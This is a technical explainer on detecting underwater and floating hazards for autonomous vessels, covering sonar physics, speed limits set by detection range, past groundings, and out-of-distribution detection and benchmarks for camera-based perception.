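An echo sounder sends a pulse of sound straight down and times the echo. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that takes 8 milliseconds to travel down and back means 6 metres of water. The sounder measures depth only beneath the hull, so how much warning it gives depends on how steeply the bottom rises. For example, a vessel with 2.5 metres of clearance would travel 50 metres between the first shallower reading and contact if it approached a bar that rises 1 metre in every 20, but only 5 metres if the bar rises 1 metre in every 2.

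The steeper a shoal, the less warning an echo sounder gives, as two groundings in the Canadian Arctic show. The passenger ship *Akademik Ioffe* ran onto a rocky shoal at 7.6 knots on 24 August 2018, in narrows without an adequate survey. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M18C0225*, the ship had 100 metres of water under the keel about four minutes before impact, 50 metres at 94 seconds and 14 metres at 35 seconds, when the officer of the watch first noticed the decreasing depth. The crew had turned off the echo sounders' shallow-water alarms. The passage plan gave 50 metres as the least depth on the route, and an alarm at that depth would have left the ship about 370 metres to stop, which might have been enough. In August 2010, the cruise ship *Clipper Adventurer* struck a much steeper shoal. Its face rises 85 metres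 from the seabed, according to the magazine *Coordinates*, and an echo sounder gives hardly any warning of such a steep rise.

Side-scan sonar covers more of the bottom. It sends fan-shaped pulses to both sides, and each pulse adds a thin strip to an image as the vessel moves. It also works in water too muddy for a camera. *In Situ Monitoring and Predictive Modeling of Harmful Algal Blooms* (2026) describes an autonomous boat with two side-scan sonars on False River, a lake. The images were grainy, but they showed a change in the texture of the lakebed and some long, thin objects that may have been rope.

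Side-scan sonar, however, shows an object only once the vessel is level with it. Morris (2015), in *Automated Detection of Submerged Navigational Obstructions in Freshwater Impoundments*, therefore used a cheap side-scan unit to build a map for later trips. He recorded sonar video on three days at Lake Lavon in Texas, where dead timber stands on the bottom and the water level changes. Software detected objects that rose from the lakebed and estimated the probability that each square of a grid held a hazard at a given height. A single echo gives the distance to an object but not the angle, so the object could lie anywhere along an arc. Repeated passes help to narrow down its position. Given the day's water level and a boat's draught, the map shows which areas to avoid. The method suits standing timber and sunken wrecks but not drifting trunks, which would have moved by the next trip.

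A mechanically scanning sonar can scan ahead in only one direction at a time, because a motor turns a single beam. The one in *Field Testing of a Stochastic Planner for ASV Navigation Using Satellite Images* (2023) takes about 3.5 seconds to sweep 120 degrees out to 20 metres. Its developers set the detection thresholds by hand, using data from a lake and a stormwater pond, so another team would probably have to retune them for a tidal river.

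### How forward-looking sonar forms a picture

A multibeam forward-looking sonar covers its whole field of view with each pulse and picks up the echoes with a row of small receivers. An echo from the left reaches the left end of the row slightly before the right end, so a processor can pick out echoes from that direction by delaying the earlier signals to line up with the later ones and adding them together. The processor repeats this step, called beamforming, for each direction and calculates distance from the time each echo takes to return. A horizontal row of receivers gives only distance and bearing, so the sonar also needs a vertical row to estimate an object's depth.

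*Robust Detection for Mills Cross Sonar* (2023) describes a sonar with both rows mounted on DriX, an uncrewed surface vessel. Each pulse is 120 degrees wide and 9 degrees high. Its upper edge grazes the surface, and its lower edge meets a seabed 50 metres down at a distance of about 300 metres. The receivers split the echoes into beams 2 degrees across, horizontally and vertically. The test target was a rigid sphere, 71 centimetres in diameter, hung 25 metres below the surface. A hard, round object in the middle of deep water is close to an ideal case.

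### Why the range shrinks in a river

Where the bed is only 5 metres down, the lower edge of the same pulse would reach it after about 30 metres. Beyond that distance, echoes from the bed, the surface and a submerged object can all arrive at the same moment.

The viewing angle also becomes very shallow. In an invented example, a sonar sits 2 metres below the surface of a river 5 metres deep. Its line of sight to the bed slopes down by less than 3 degrees at 60 metres and by 1.4 degrees at 120 metres. Most of the sound that hits the bed at such an angle glances off and continues up the river. A beam 2 degrees high is 4.2 metres tall at 120 metres, nearly the full depth of the water, so the sonar may detect an object there without showing whether the vessel could pass over it. An uncorrected 1-degree pitch of the bow would also shift the beam by about 2 metres at that distance.

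The underside of the water surface acts like a mirror for sound, so an echo from a rock can reach the sonar both directly and by way of the surface. The rock may then appear twice, or the two echoes may partly cancel and make it fade from the image. Bubbles from breaking waves, weirs and other vessels' wakes scatter and absorb sound. A dense patch of them can look like a solid obstacle and hide a real one behind it.

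Sonar can work less well in an estuary with layers of fresh and salt water than in either kind of water alone. Sound travels at roughly 1,450 metres per second in cool river water and 1,490 in sea water at the same temperature. A beam passing from the slower layer into the faster one bends towards the horizontal, and it cannot enter the faster layer if it slopes down by less than about 13 degrees (the angle whose cosine is 1,450/1,490). A sonar in the river water, 2 metres above the boundary, can therefore send sound directly into the salt water only across the nearest 9 metres or so of that boundary. Sound that enters at just over the limiting angle continues almost horizontally, so the sonar may still detect an object farther ahead in the salt water, but only a thin slice of the beam takes that path and the echo is weak. A smaller difference in salt between the layers does less harm, but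 the difference changes with the tide and the rain. During Sonardyne's demonstrations of its navigation sonar, run-off from farmland and Dartmoor changed the sound-speed profile every hour, according to Hydro International's *Sonar Demonstrations Show Way Ahead for Vessel Navigation*. A Sonardyne manager said in the article that the sonar still performed exceptionally. However, Trevorrow (2002), a Canadian defence researcher, found in *An Evaluation of Side-Looking 12 and 100 kHz Sonars for Continuous Surveillance* that changes in flow had a "drastic impact" in a shallow channel, and recommended measuring the water continuously alongside the sonar.

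Waterlogged wood returns a weak echo because it is acoustically similar to the water around it. Sound reflects where the *acoustic impedance* (density multiplied by the speed of sound) changes. For a beam that strikes a large flat surface squarely, the reflected share of the energy is

((Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁))²

where Z₁ is the impedance of the water and Z₂ that of the object. With invented values, a rock with five times the impedance of water reflects 44 percent, while a soaked trunk with 1.2 times the impedance reflects 0.8 percent. The sound spreads out on its way to a small object and again on its way back, so the energy of the echo falls with roughly the fourth power of distance. If a sonar can just detect the rock at 120 metres, it can detect a trunk of the same size and shape at about 44. The loss may be greater where echoes from the riverbed, rather than noise, set the limit. A freshly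 fallen log that still holds air reflects much better, but it also floats higher, where a camera has some chance of detecting it.

With a lower detection threshold, a system would detect the trunk from farther away, but it would also detect many other things. Quidu, Hetet and colleagues, who used a forward-looking sonar at sea, list shoals of fish and seaweed as harmless obstacles that a system has to distinguish from wrecks and tethered objects.

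### Claimed ranges

Manufacturers quote much longer distances. According to promotional text on gCaptain, FarSounder's Argos sonars can detect shallow bottoms and submerged debris up to 1,000 metres ahead. Marine Technology News gives Sonardyne's figures for its NOAS sonar as 600 metres over a 90-degree field of view, and 1,500 metres over 180 degrees in a mode for navigation and for detecting underwater intruders. Neither claim comes with a target size, a water depth or a probability of detection, so a designer can't use either to set a speed.

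Independent trials of ship-mounted navigation sonar against logs or fresh sandbars are hard to find. Henley and Zimmerman (2017) compared depths from a FarSounder sonar with US government survey data, but both worked for FarSounder, and accurate depths don't show how far away the sonar can detect debris. Defense Advancement's *Independent Study Highlights ISS360HD Sonar Accuracy Range Capabilities* promotes an outside comparison of two sonars, one of them a compact model for underwater vehicles with a claimed range of 100 metres. In *Rotation-invariant shipwreck recognition with forward-looking sonar* (2019), the team set a sonar with a maximum range of 120 metres to 30 and 35 metres. Those settings suited close inspection of a 27-metre wreck but left most of the sonar's range untested.

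### From detection range to a speed limit

After a sonar first picks up a hazard, the vessel keeps its speed *v* for *t* seconds while software confirms the echo and the engines go astern. In that time it covers v·t metres. If it then slows at a steady rate *a*, it needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2a) metres. With a margin for errors in position and range, the condition for stopping in time is

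v·t + v²/(2a) + margin ≤ detection range

A hypothetical vessel with a delay of t = 4 seconds, a braking deceleration of a = 0.15 metres per second squared and a margin of 20 metres can travel at about 4.9 metres per second (9.5 knots) if its detection range is 120 metres. It would cover 20 metres during the delay and 80 while braking. With a range of 60 metres, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second (5.7 knots). Halving the range leaves about 60 percent of the speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the soaked trunk at 44 metres, the limit is just over 2 metres per second.

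The second column of speeds below assumes that the software takes ten seconds longer to confirm an echo.

| Detection range | Highest speed, t = 4 s | Highest speed, t = 14 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 60 m | 2.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 120 m | 4.9 m/s | 3.8 m/s |
| 300 m | 8.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |

The extra delay halves the permitted speed at a detection range of 30 metres but reduces it by only about 15 percent at 300 metres. A vessel relying on short-range sonar therefore has to decide quickly, which is difficult because faint echoes take the longest to confirm.

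Ships brake far more gently than the vessel in this example. The *Clipper Adventurer* had a forward-looking sonar in its bow with a range of 330 metres over a 90-degree field of view, or 440 metres over 60 degrees. *Clipper Adventurer Grounding* (2018) calculates that at 13.9 knots the ship would have covered those distances in 46 and 61 seconds. International rules require a ship to be able to stop within fifteen of its own lengths, and from this the paper allows up to 7.2 minutes for a full stop, including 30 seconds to reverse the engines. If the ship slowed evenly over the remaining time, its deceleration would be about 0.018 metres per second squared. With that value and no margin, the condition gives a maximum speed of about 5.7 knots for 330 metres and 6.7 knots for 440. These speeds are rough, because the ship may have braked harder than the rule requires, which would raise them,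 but water resistance slows a ship less at low speed, which would lower them.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M10H0006* records that the sonar was out of order. Professional Mariner quotes the investigators' conclusion that 13.9 knots was "probably not prudent" without it. By the arithmetic above, 13.9 knots would have been about twice the safe speed even with the sonar working. An autonomous vessel's envelope should therefore tie its speed to the range its sonar is currently achieving, not just require a sonar on board.

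### What a following current changes

A sandbar is fixed to the ground, so the *v* in the condition must be speed over the ground. Suppose the invented vessel has a current of 1.5 metres per second behind it. With a detection range of 120 metres, it may still travel at 4.9 metres per second over the ground, but only 3.4 of that can come from its own motion through the water. To stop over the ground, it must be moving astern through the water at 1.5 metres per second. Water resistance helps to slow it only until it matches the current. After that, the current pushes it towards the bar, so *a* will be lower than in still water. If the engines only bring it to rest relative to the water, it drifts through the 20-metre margin in 13 seconds.

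A limit on ground speed may also be too low for the vessel to steer. If the rudder needs a flow of at least 1.5 metres per second, a vessel with this current behind it must travel at least 3.0 metres per second over the ground to keep steering, but a 60-metre range allows only 2.9. The operator would have to wait for the tide to turn. Heading into the same current, the vessel could keep steering while hardly moving over the ground. For a trunk drifting with the water, the relevant speed is the vessel's speed through the water. For a trunk caught on the bottom, it is speed over the ground, as it is for the bar.

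### ReefCat: deciding where to point the beam

A small boat may lack the room or power for a multibeam sonar. *Mechanical Sonar Scanning Strategies for Fast Underwater Obstacle Detection* (Luck, Burgess-Limerick and Chung, 2025) describes a cheaper arrangement on the ReefCat, an autonomous boat for surveying coral on the Great Barrier Reef. The boat has two mechanically scanning sonars, each with a beam 2 degrees wide and 25 degrees high. At a range of 20 metres, each sonar takes 15 seconds to make a full turn. Even with the two beams half a turn apart, more than 7.5 seconds pass between scans of the water straight ahead. At 5 knots the boat covers over 19 metres in that time, almost the whole range of the sonar.

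The boat can look ahead more often if the sonars sweep a narrower sector. The team chose how far the boat may advance between looks, *d*, and derived the width of the sector from it:

w = d·M / (v·tₛ)

Here *M* is the angle between neighbouring beam positions and *tₛ* is the time each position takes. At 5 knots, with *d* set to 1 metre and the finest step of 0.9 degrees, the sector is only about 9 degrees wide. Steps four times as large widen the sector to about 25 degrees but give a coarser picture. The two sonars sweep overlapping sectors.

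The team's adaptive strategy scans in coarse steps until an echo suggests an obstacle. One sonar then rescans that spot in fine steps while the other keeps covering the water ahead. As the boat nears a turn, one sonar also scans in the new direction. The software keeps a map divided into 12.5-centimetre squares, and each echo raises or lowers the probability that a square contains an obstacle. The software plans around a square only when that probability reaches 80 percent. Repeated scans matter because a faint echo has to recur several times to reach that threshold.

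Luck and colleagues compared the strategies only in simulation. They tested each one in 90 runs, covering ten random obstacle courses at 2, 4 and 6 knots and at three echo strengths, and counted the runs in which the boat never had to slow down or stop for an obstacle. These made up 70 percent of runs with the adaptive strategy and 41 percent with a plain sweep that narrowed with speed. In preliminary tests of a fixed 100-degree sweep, they made up 22 percent. Compared with the plain sweep, the adaptive strategy therefore cut the share of runs with an intervention by about half, from 59 percent to 30. In their introduction, the researchers describe this as a 70 percent reduction in interventions, but that figure is the relative increase in runs without one.

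The advantage was uneven. With the strongest echoes, the adaptive strategy completed every course at 2 and 4 knots without slowing. With the weakest echoes, the relevant case for soaked wood, it passed no farther from obstacles than the plain sweep (0.72 metres on average against 0.75). It did worst at sharp turns because the planner's route was made of straight lines, so it scanned along a path the boat could not follow.

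The team tested only the mapping in the field, on the Brisbane River. When compared by eye, the maps matched satellite images well. On the sonar's scale of 0 to 255, echoes from concrete bollards measured more than 150, but those from a river bank 40 metres away sometimes measured only 30. The boat's own wake could also show up as an obstacle. Shallow water adds another problem because the sonar's tall beam cannot separate an echo near the surface from one near the bottom. If the bed lies 3 metres below the sonar, the beam reaches it about 14 metres ahead, and the software could mistake the riverbed for an obstacle.

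### Acting on a faint echo

Waiting for 80 percent certainty makes sense when an unnecessary detour costs about as much as a missed obstacle, which is seldom true of a trunk that can hole the hull. Morency, Stilwell and Krauss (2023), in *Use of a low-cost forward-looking sonar for collision avoidance in small AUVs*, let the two costs decide. Their work concerned an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), but the rule carries over to a surface vessel. For each available manoeuvre the software calculates an *expected loss* and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest:

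expected loss = cost of the manoeuvre + probability of collision × cost of a collision

Suppose a collision means a loss of 1,000 units and a detour a loss of 5. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.) After a faint echo, the estimated chance of collision is 2 percent on the present course and 0.1 percent after a turn. The expected loss is 20 units if the vessel carries on and 6 if it turns (5 for the detour and 1 for the remaining risk of collision), so it should turn, even though there is most likely nothing there.

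Each new pulse updates the probability of an obstacle by Bayes' rule. If an echo of a certain strength is four times as likely with an obstacle present as without one, it raises a probability of 2 percent to 7.5 percent. Three such echoes in a row raise it to 57 percent if they are independent. They are not independent when, for example, a patch of weed returns the same false echo every time.

Morency and colleagues tested the method in Claytor Lake, Virginia, with a prototype sonar that had nine wide beams and a range of 50 metres. The target was a foam pool noodle, which gives a weak echo, on a line anchored to the lakebed. The vehicle ran back and forth past it 10 metres below the surface and avoided it in all five runs. In the run they describe in detail, the vehicle wavered between turning left and right until it was about 20 metres away, where the echo became strong enough for a consistent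 turn. If a surface vessel with the braking and delay of the earlier example used this sonar with a 5-metre margin, a range of 50 metres would allow a speed of 3.1 metres per second. A designer should instead assume a range of 20 metres, which would allow only 1.6 metres per second.

The lake was an easier test site than a river, with the target 15 metres above the bottom and well below the surface. Noise from passing boats still caused many false alarms, but each led to only a small detour because the planner steered the vehicle back to its route. The team also found that a strong, distant echo could outweigh a faint, close one and send the vehicle towards the nearer object, so they gave nearby echoes more weight. The vehicle had to keep moving to steer and could only turn, climb or dive. A surface vessel can usually stop as well, though stopping has its own drawbacks.

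### More sensors, less speed or a newer survey

These measures protect against different hazards, so a designer can only partly trade one for another.

| Hazard | Newer survey | Forward-looking sonar | Lower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved sandbar | Effective until the bed moves again | May show a steep face, but a gentle slope is hard to tell from the bed | Gives the echo sounder time to be useful |
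| Uncharted rock | Effective for decades | Strong echo, the most favourable case | Shortens the stop |
| Drifting, waterlogged trunk | No help | Weak echo at short range | Shortens the stop and softens the blow |

Lowering speed is the only measure that helps with all three, and it needs no new equipment. The time lost depends on how much of the route requires it. At 2.9 metres per second instead of 4.9, the invented vessel loses 47 minutes over 20 kilometres but little more than 2 minutes over a single kilometre of shifting bed. A vessel cannot always slow down, however. The *Akademik Ioffe* needed about 8 knots to keep steering in the wind and swell, and it was moving at roughly that speed when it ran aground.

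A sonar would probably add little to the price of a large ship, but the ship may need more than a kilometre to stop, so it gains more from a fresh survey, whose cost many ships can share. Weekly chart updates at Oregon Inlet would cost an estimated $25,000 a year, which is modest for a busy port but a lot for one small operator. A survey boat or small river vessel can stop within a few lengths, so a scanning sonar with a range of 20 or 30 metres is worth having if the boat moves slowly enough to use it. Multibeam sonar is most worthwhile for a mid-sized cargo vessel on a river with heavy debris, because neither a survey nor an echo sounder will find a tree trunk in its path.

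Before paying for any of these, an operator should make sure existing warnings reach the vessel. *Clipper Adventurer Grounding* recounts that the Canadian authorities broadcast a notice about the shoal in September 2007, nearly three years before the ship ran aground on it. The notice gave the position of an isolated rock with 3.3 metres of water over it, where the chart showed 29 metres. It was still on the coast guard's website when the ship sailed, but the ship's managers had not subscribed to the service that would have faxed it to the bridge.

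## Recognising unfamiliar input to a learned perception system

If no warning has reached the vessel, its software has to recognise a hazard from sensor data. At the surface, it usually runs camera images through a learned detector, which gives an answer even for objects that were not in its training images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector monitors for such unfamiliar inputs at runtime. It scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

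### Scores from the classifier's own output

A classifier that knows boats, buoys and birds first calculates a raw score for each class, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class c = e^(f_c) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_C))

Here f_c is the logit for class c, and C is the number of classes. The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest confidence is below, say, 0.7. This catches images that fall between classes, such as a distant shape that could be a boat or a buoy.

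Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, however. In an invented example, a photograph of a boat gets logits of 12 for "boat", 4 for "buoy" and 3 for "bird", while the mat of reeds with the refrigerator in it gets 5, −3 and −4. "Boat" leads by the same amounts in both cases, so the confidence is 99.95 percent for both, although the reeds match every class much less well. The energy score keeps this information:

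E(x) = −T · log(e^(f₁/T) + e^(f₂/T) + … + e^(f_C/T))

With the temperature T set to 1, the boat has an energy of −12.0 and the reeds −5.0. Higher energy means a more unusual image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image have almost the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Developers can widen this gap by also training the network on a collection of unusual images and penalising it whenever one of them has an energy below a set margin, a variant described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). An older method, ODIN, uses the network's confidence instead of energy. According to *Igeood* (2022), ODIN raises the temperature and shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that increases the confidence. This shift usually increases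 confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

All of these scores can miss the upright steel drum that looks like a buoy, because its logit for "buoy" is high. Glare washes out the image, which can lower every logit and set off a false alarm over an ordinary buoy.

### Distance, disagreement and reconstruction

Before it calculates logits, a network condenses each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, its *features*. A distance-based monitor measures how far the features of a new image lie from those of the training images. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, counts in standard deviations, because some features vary more than others. For two features that vary independently it is

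distance = √((d₁/s₁)² + (d₂/s₂)²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the new image's differences from the training average and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the training set. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 4, an image that differs by 4 on both features has a distance of √(16 + 1) = 4.1, nearly all of it from the first.

This can catch the reeds if the network has a feature for their ragged texture. But a network learns the features that help it tell its classes apart. If the outline is enough to separate boats from buoys, a trunk with a boat-like outline may have features close to those of boats. But foam around a familiar buoy can move the buoy's features far from the average.

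Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) generalise this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither an uncertain prediction nor a large distance in feature space is the same as an unfamiliar input. They found that larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on outliers do not remove this mismatch. For example, a system can be uncertain about a blurred boat, although boats are familiar to it, and confident about the unfamiliar drum. The objection seems correct, but it matters less on a vessel than in a laboratory, because a blurred boat is also a good reason to slow down, although a method that relies on uncertainty would still miss the drum.

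An *ensemble* is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same task, each from a different random start, so that a monitor can compare their outputs. Suppose five networks give a patch of foam probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 of being an obstacle. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.3. Networks often disagree like this on inputs that the training images covered poorly. If all five outputs were 0.5, the average would be the same, but the lack of disagreement would make the patch more likely to be of a familiar but ambiguous kind. Ensembles can catch odd debris and unusual light, but they fail when all the networks make the same mistake. That is likely for the drum because the networks all learned from the same photographs of buoys. Ensembles also multiply the computing time by the number of networks.

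A reconstruction monitor uses a network, trained only on ordinary scenes, that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, so it rises when the image contains something the network has not learned to rebuild, such as a brightly painted section of a broken dock. Sun glitter and breaking foam also give high scores, because a short code can't capture their fine, random patterns. A smooth dark log on dark water may give a low score, because the network can rebuild a smooth dark patch even if its training images contained no logs.

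### Treating everything that is not water as an obstacle

Another approach detects obstacles without identifying what they are. In *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*, Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015) note that an obstacle may be a floating piece of wood, a scuba diver, a pier or part of the shore. Their software divides each image into regions and detects whatever interrupts the water. Later systems use a learned network to label every pixel as water, sky or obstacle (semantic segmentation). *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) describes this as anomaly segmentation, because all obstacles go into a single class. By contrast, the object detector Faster R-CNN cannot find arbitrary obstacles without additional training data, according to *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface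 vehicles* (2020).

Segmentation is probably the best of these methods for the reeds with the refrigerator, because the planner only has to know that something solid is in the way. But segmentation does not convey what an object means, so a diver's flag is treated as just another obstacle. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tries to supply that meaning with a vision-language model, which also selects a cautious manoeuvre.

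Segmentation avoids having to learn every object, but the network must instead learn every appearance of water, which is also hard. Water can be brown, green, rippled, white with foam or almost as reflective as a mirror. A network can mistake the reflection of a bridge pier for a real pier, or the edge of a wake for the edge of a solid object. Networks make fewer of these errors when they also use the preceding images, because foam dissolves within seconds while a log keeps its shape. *MULTIAQUA* (2025) describes an extension of this kind that reduced the false obstacles caused by the water surface.

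Other cameras help with some of these errors. Light reflected off water is partly polarised, so a polarimetric camera, which records polarisation, can weaken reflections. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) uses such cameras to find floating waste. It warns that combining different types of sensor requires close alignment in time and position, and that poor alignment can make detection worse. *HydroMap* (2026) maps the water surface from stereo images, but glare and reflections on mirror-like water could leave holes in the map or place reflected structures in open water. It assumes that the surface is locally still and leaves waves and wakes to future work.

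### What the 2025 and 2026 challenges found

The Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi) runs an annual competition for software that processes images taken from small vessels. Several of its tracks use LaRS (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a dataset of scenes on lakes, rivers and seas that includes more than 4,000 key images with a label for every pixel.

The organisers count a boat, buoy, swimmer or other moving obstacle as found if the software's obstacle region covers enough of it. *Recall* is the share of labelled obstacles that the software finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported obstacles that are real. The F1 score combines the two:

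F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program could get a high F1 by marking the whole image as one obstacle, because it would find everything and make only one false report. The organisers therefore multiply F1 by the mean overlap between predicted and labelled regions, and call the product Q.

In the 2025 edition, 16 teams entered the main obstacle track. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, WaterFormer, reached a Q of 83.2, against 78.1 for the previous year's winner. Recall rose from 83 to 88 percent and precision from 77 to 82 percent. WaterFormer still missed about one labelled obstacle in eight, and it processed only 1.7 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

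Another track required systems to process at least 30 images a second on a small processor that a boat could carry. The 2025 winner found 68 percent of obstacles, and 66 percent of the obstacles it reported were real. The previous winner found 71 percent, but only 49 percent of those it reported were real. The improvement therefore came from reporting fewer false obstacles, although the 2025 winner missed slightly more real ones.

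The 2026 edition had no unrestricted obstacle track. It repeated the small-processor track and the panoptic segmentation track, in which software must also separate and name individual objects. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly lower winning scores in both.

| Track | Measure | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, any hardware | Q | 83.2 | No such track |
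| Obstacles, small processor | Q | 64.2 | 61.9 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality | 53.9 | 53.5 |

Neither repeated task showed clear progress, but different teams entered each year, so the table doesn't show that the technology got worse. In the panoptic track, the organisers' own system, PanSR, scored 57.3 in both years. No entrant beat it overall, although the 2026 winner did better at night, under heavy reflections, in fog and in scenes with plants or debris. The winner's panoptic quality was 95.8 for water, sky and fixed structures but only 37.7 for moving obstacles.

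Two other 2026 tracks tested perception in darkness. One combined data from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and lidar. The winning team's predictions of moving obstacles overlapped the labelled obstacles by 78.8 percent in daylight but 35.4 percent at night. The night-time overlap for the other two teams fell to 7.4 and 13.5 percent. The other track used only thermal images, and 63 percent of the labelled objects in them were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Its winner combined six models and took two to three minutes per image, far too slow to avoid a collision.

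The most persistent failures involved very small objects. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) listed tiny objects and unfamiliar reflections as open problems. In 2025 the software still had difficulty with small, thin or ambiguous objects, including one strong reflection. In 2026 even PanSR missed some obstacles in a scene with many small ones.

A vessel can miss an object in one image and still avoid it, because the object appears larger as the vessel approaches. A low log, however, stays very thin in the image until the vessel is close. In an invented example, a camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree horizontal field of view, and a 4-metre log lies across the view with 5 centimetres showing. At 100 metres the log is 73 pixels long but less than one pixel high. If the software needs a height of three pixels, it can first detect the log at about 31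 metres. With a detection range of 30 metres, the invented cargo vessel with a four-second delay could safely travel at only 1.2 metres per second. The small-processor track shrinks each image to fit 768 by 384 pixels, which would cut the range to about 11 metres. No speed would then be safe, because the vessel needs a 20-metre margin.

The benchmark also covers only a small part of what vessels encounter. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) examined 38 datasets for uncrewed surface vessels and found that the very large ones, including two with about two million images each, are not public. An assessor may therefore be unable to check whether a commercial detector's training images included any debris.

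### A hidden log leaves an ordinary image

Recall in these challenges is the percentage of labelled obstacles that a program detects, and annotators can label only what they can find in the images. A tree trunk a metre down in brown water has no label, so failing to detect it does not count as a miss. A boat could therefore hit a submerged trunk even if its program had scored 100 percent.

No improvement in the detector can fix this. Every score described here is a calculation on the image. If the water over the trunk looks just like other water, the images with a trunk and the images without one produce the same range of scores. At any threshold,

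chance of an alarm with a trunk = chance of an alarm without a trunk

A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary images will also flag 1 percent of the images with a hidden trunk, by chance. To flag 95 percent of them, it would also have to flag 95 percent of images of empty water.

The argument applies only where the image contains no trace of the object. If the trunk raises a slight ripple, a sharper camera or a better detector may find it. An object that is visible only intermittently is an intermediate case. *CANSURF* (2026) describes an earlier test in which software tracking plastic debris in a stream failed or worked inconsistently on 26 items because the water kept covering them. When an item resurfaced, the software counted it as new. A vessel's software could instead store each sighting and treat the water around it as occupied for the next minute or so. For a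 trunk that never surfaces, the vessel needs a different measurement, such as a sonar echo.

### When the unfamiliar is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version of this limit. It defines OOD detection as learnable for a set of situations if some algorithm can approach the best possible rule in every one of them as its training data grow. The algorithm trains only on familiar inputs, so it doesn't know α, the share of future inputs that will be unfamiliar.

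They prove that learning then requires the following condition for every value of α:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

The hidden trunk violates this condition. The right-hand side is zero, because a rule that calls everything familiar makes no errors on images of empty water, and a rule that calls everything unfamiliar makes none on images with a trunk. But a single rule has to treat identical images alike. If 1 percent of the images contain a hidden trunk, the best rule is never to raise an alarm, and its error is 1 percent. If 60 percent do, the best rule is always to raise one, and its error is 40 percent. Photographs of empty water don't show which of these rates applies to the vessel's river. More generally, Fang and colleagues show that detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap,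 provided that the available rules could handle each kind perfectly on its own.

Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't always make detection learnable. For one common type of network, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition, but a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels can take 256^921,600 different forms, so meeting it offers little practical reassurance. The researchers also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

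Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is less discouraging if the problem has more structure. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In *uniform* learning, a designer can work out in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy. In *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm eventually reaches that accuracy, but no single number of examples is enough for every case.

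They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough even for non-uniform learning. Non-uniform learning is possible if a gap of at least some known width τ separates the two, and uniform learning is possible too if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of limited size. With a known gap, their general procedure reduces to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of some training example. Because of the gap, an input within that distance cannot be unfamiliar, but one farther away might be.

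These results favour designing for a narrow task over devising a more sophisticated score for unfamiliar input. A camera fixed at one height on a ferry that makes a single two-kilometre crossing, only in dry daylight, produces a limited range of ordinary images. An image of a floating refrigerator will probably lie well outside that range, but one of a steel drum may well fall inside it, and nobody can prove that every object the river might carry would look unfamiliar. A narrow task also means that the ferry spends more time outside its tested conditions, which in this case exclude even a rain shower.

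### AUROC and the false positive rate at 95 percent detection

Researchers usually compare OOD detectors by two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) express AUROC as the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half.

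For example, suppose four ordinary images have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 5 and 9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one ordinary and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5, which is also the value for the hidden trunk.

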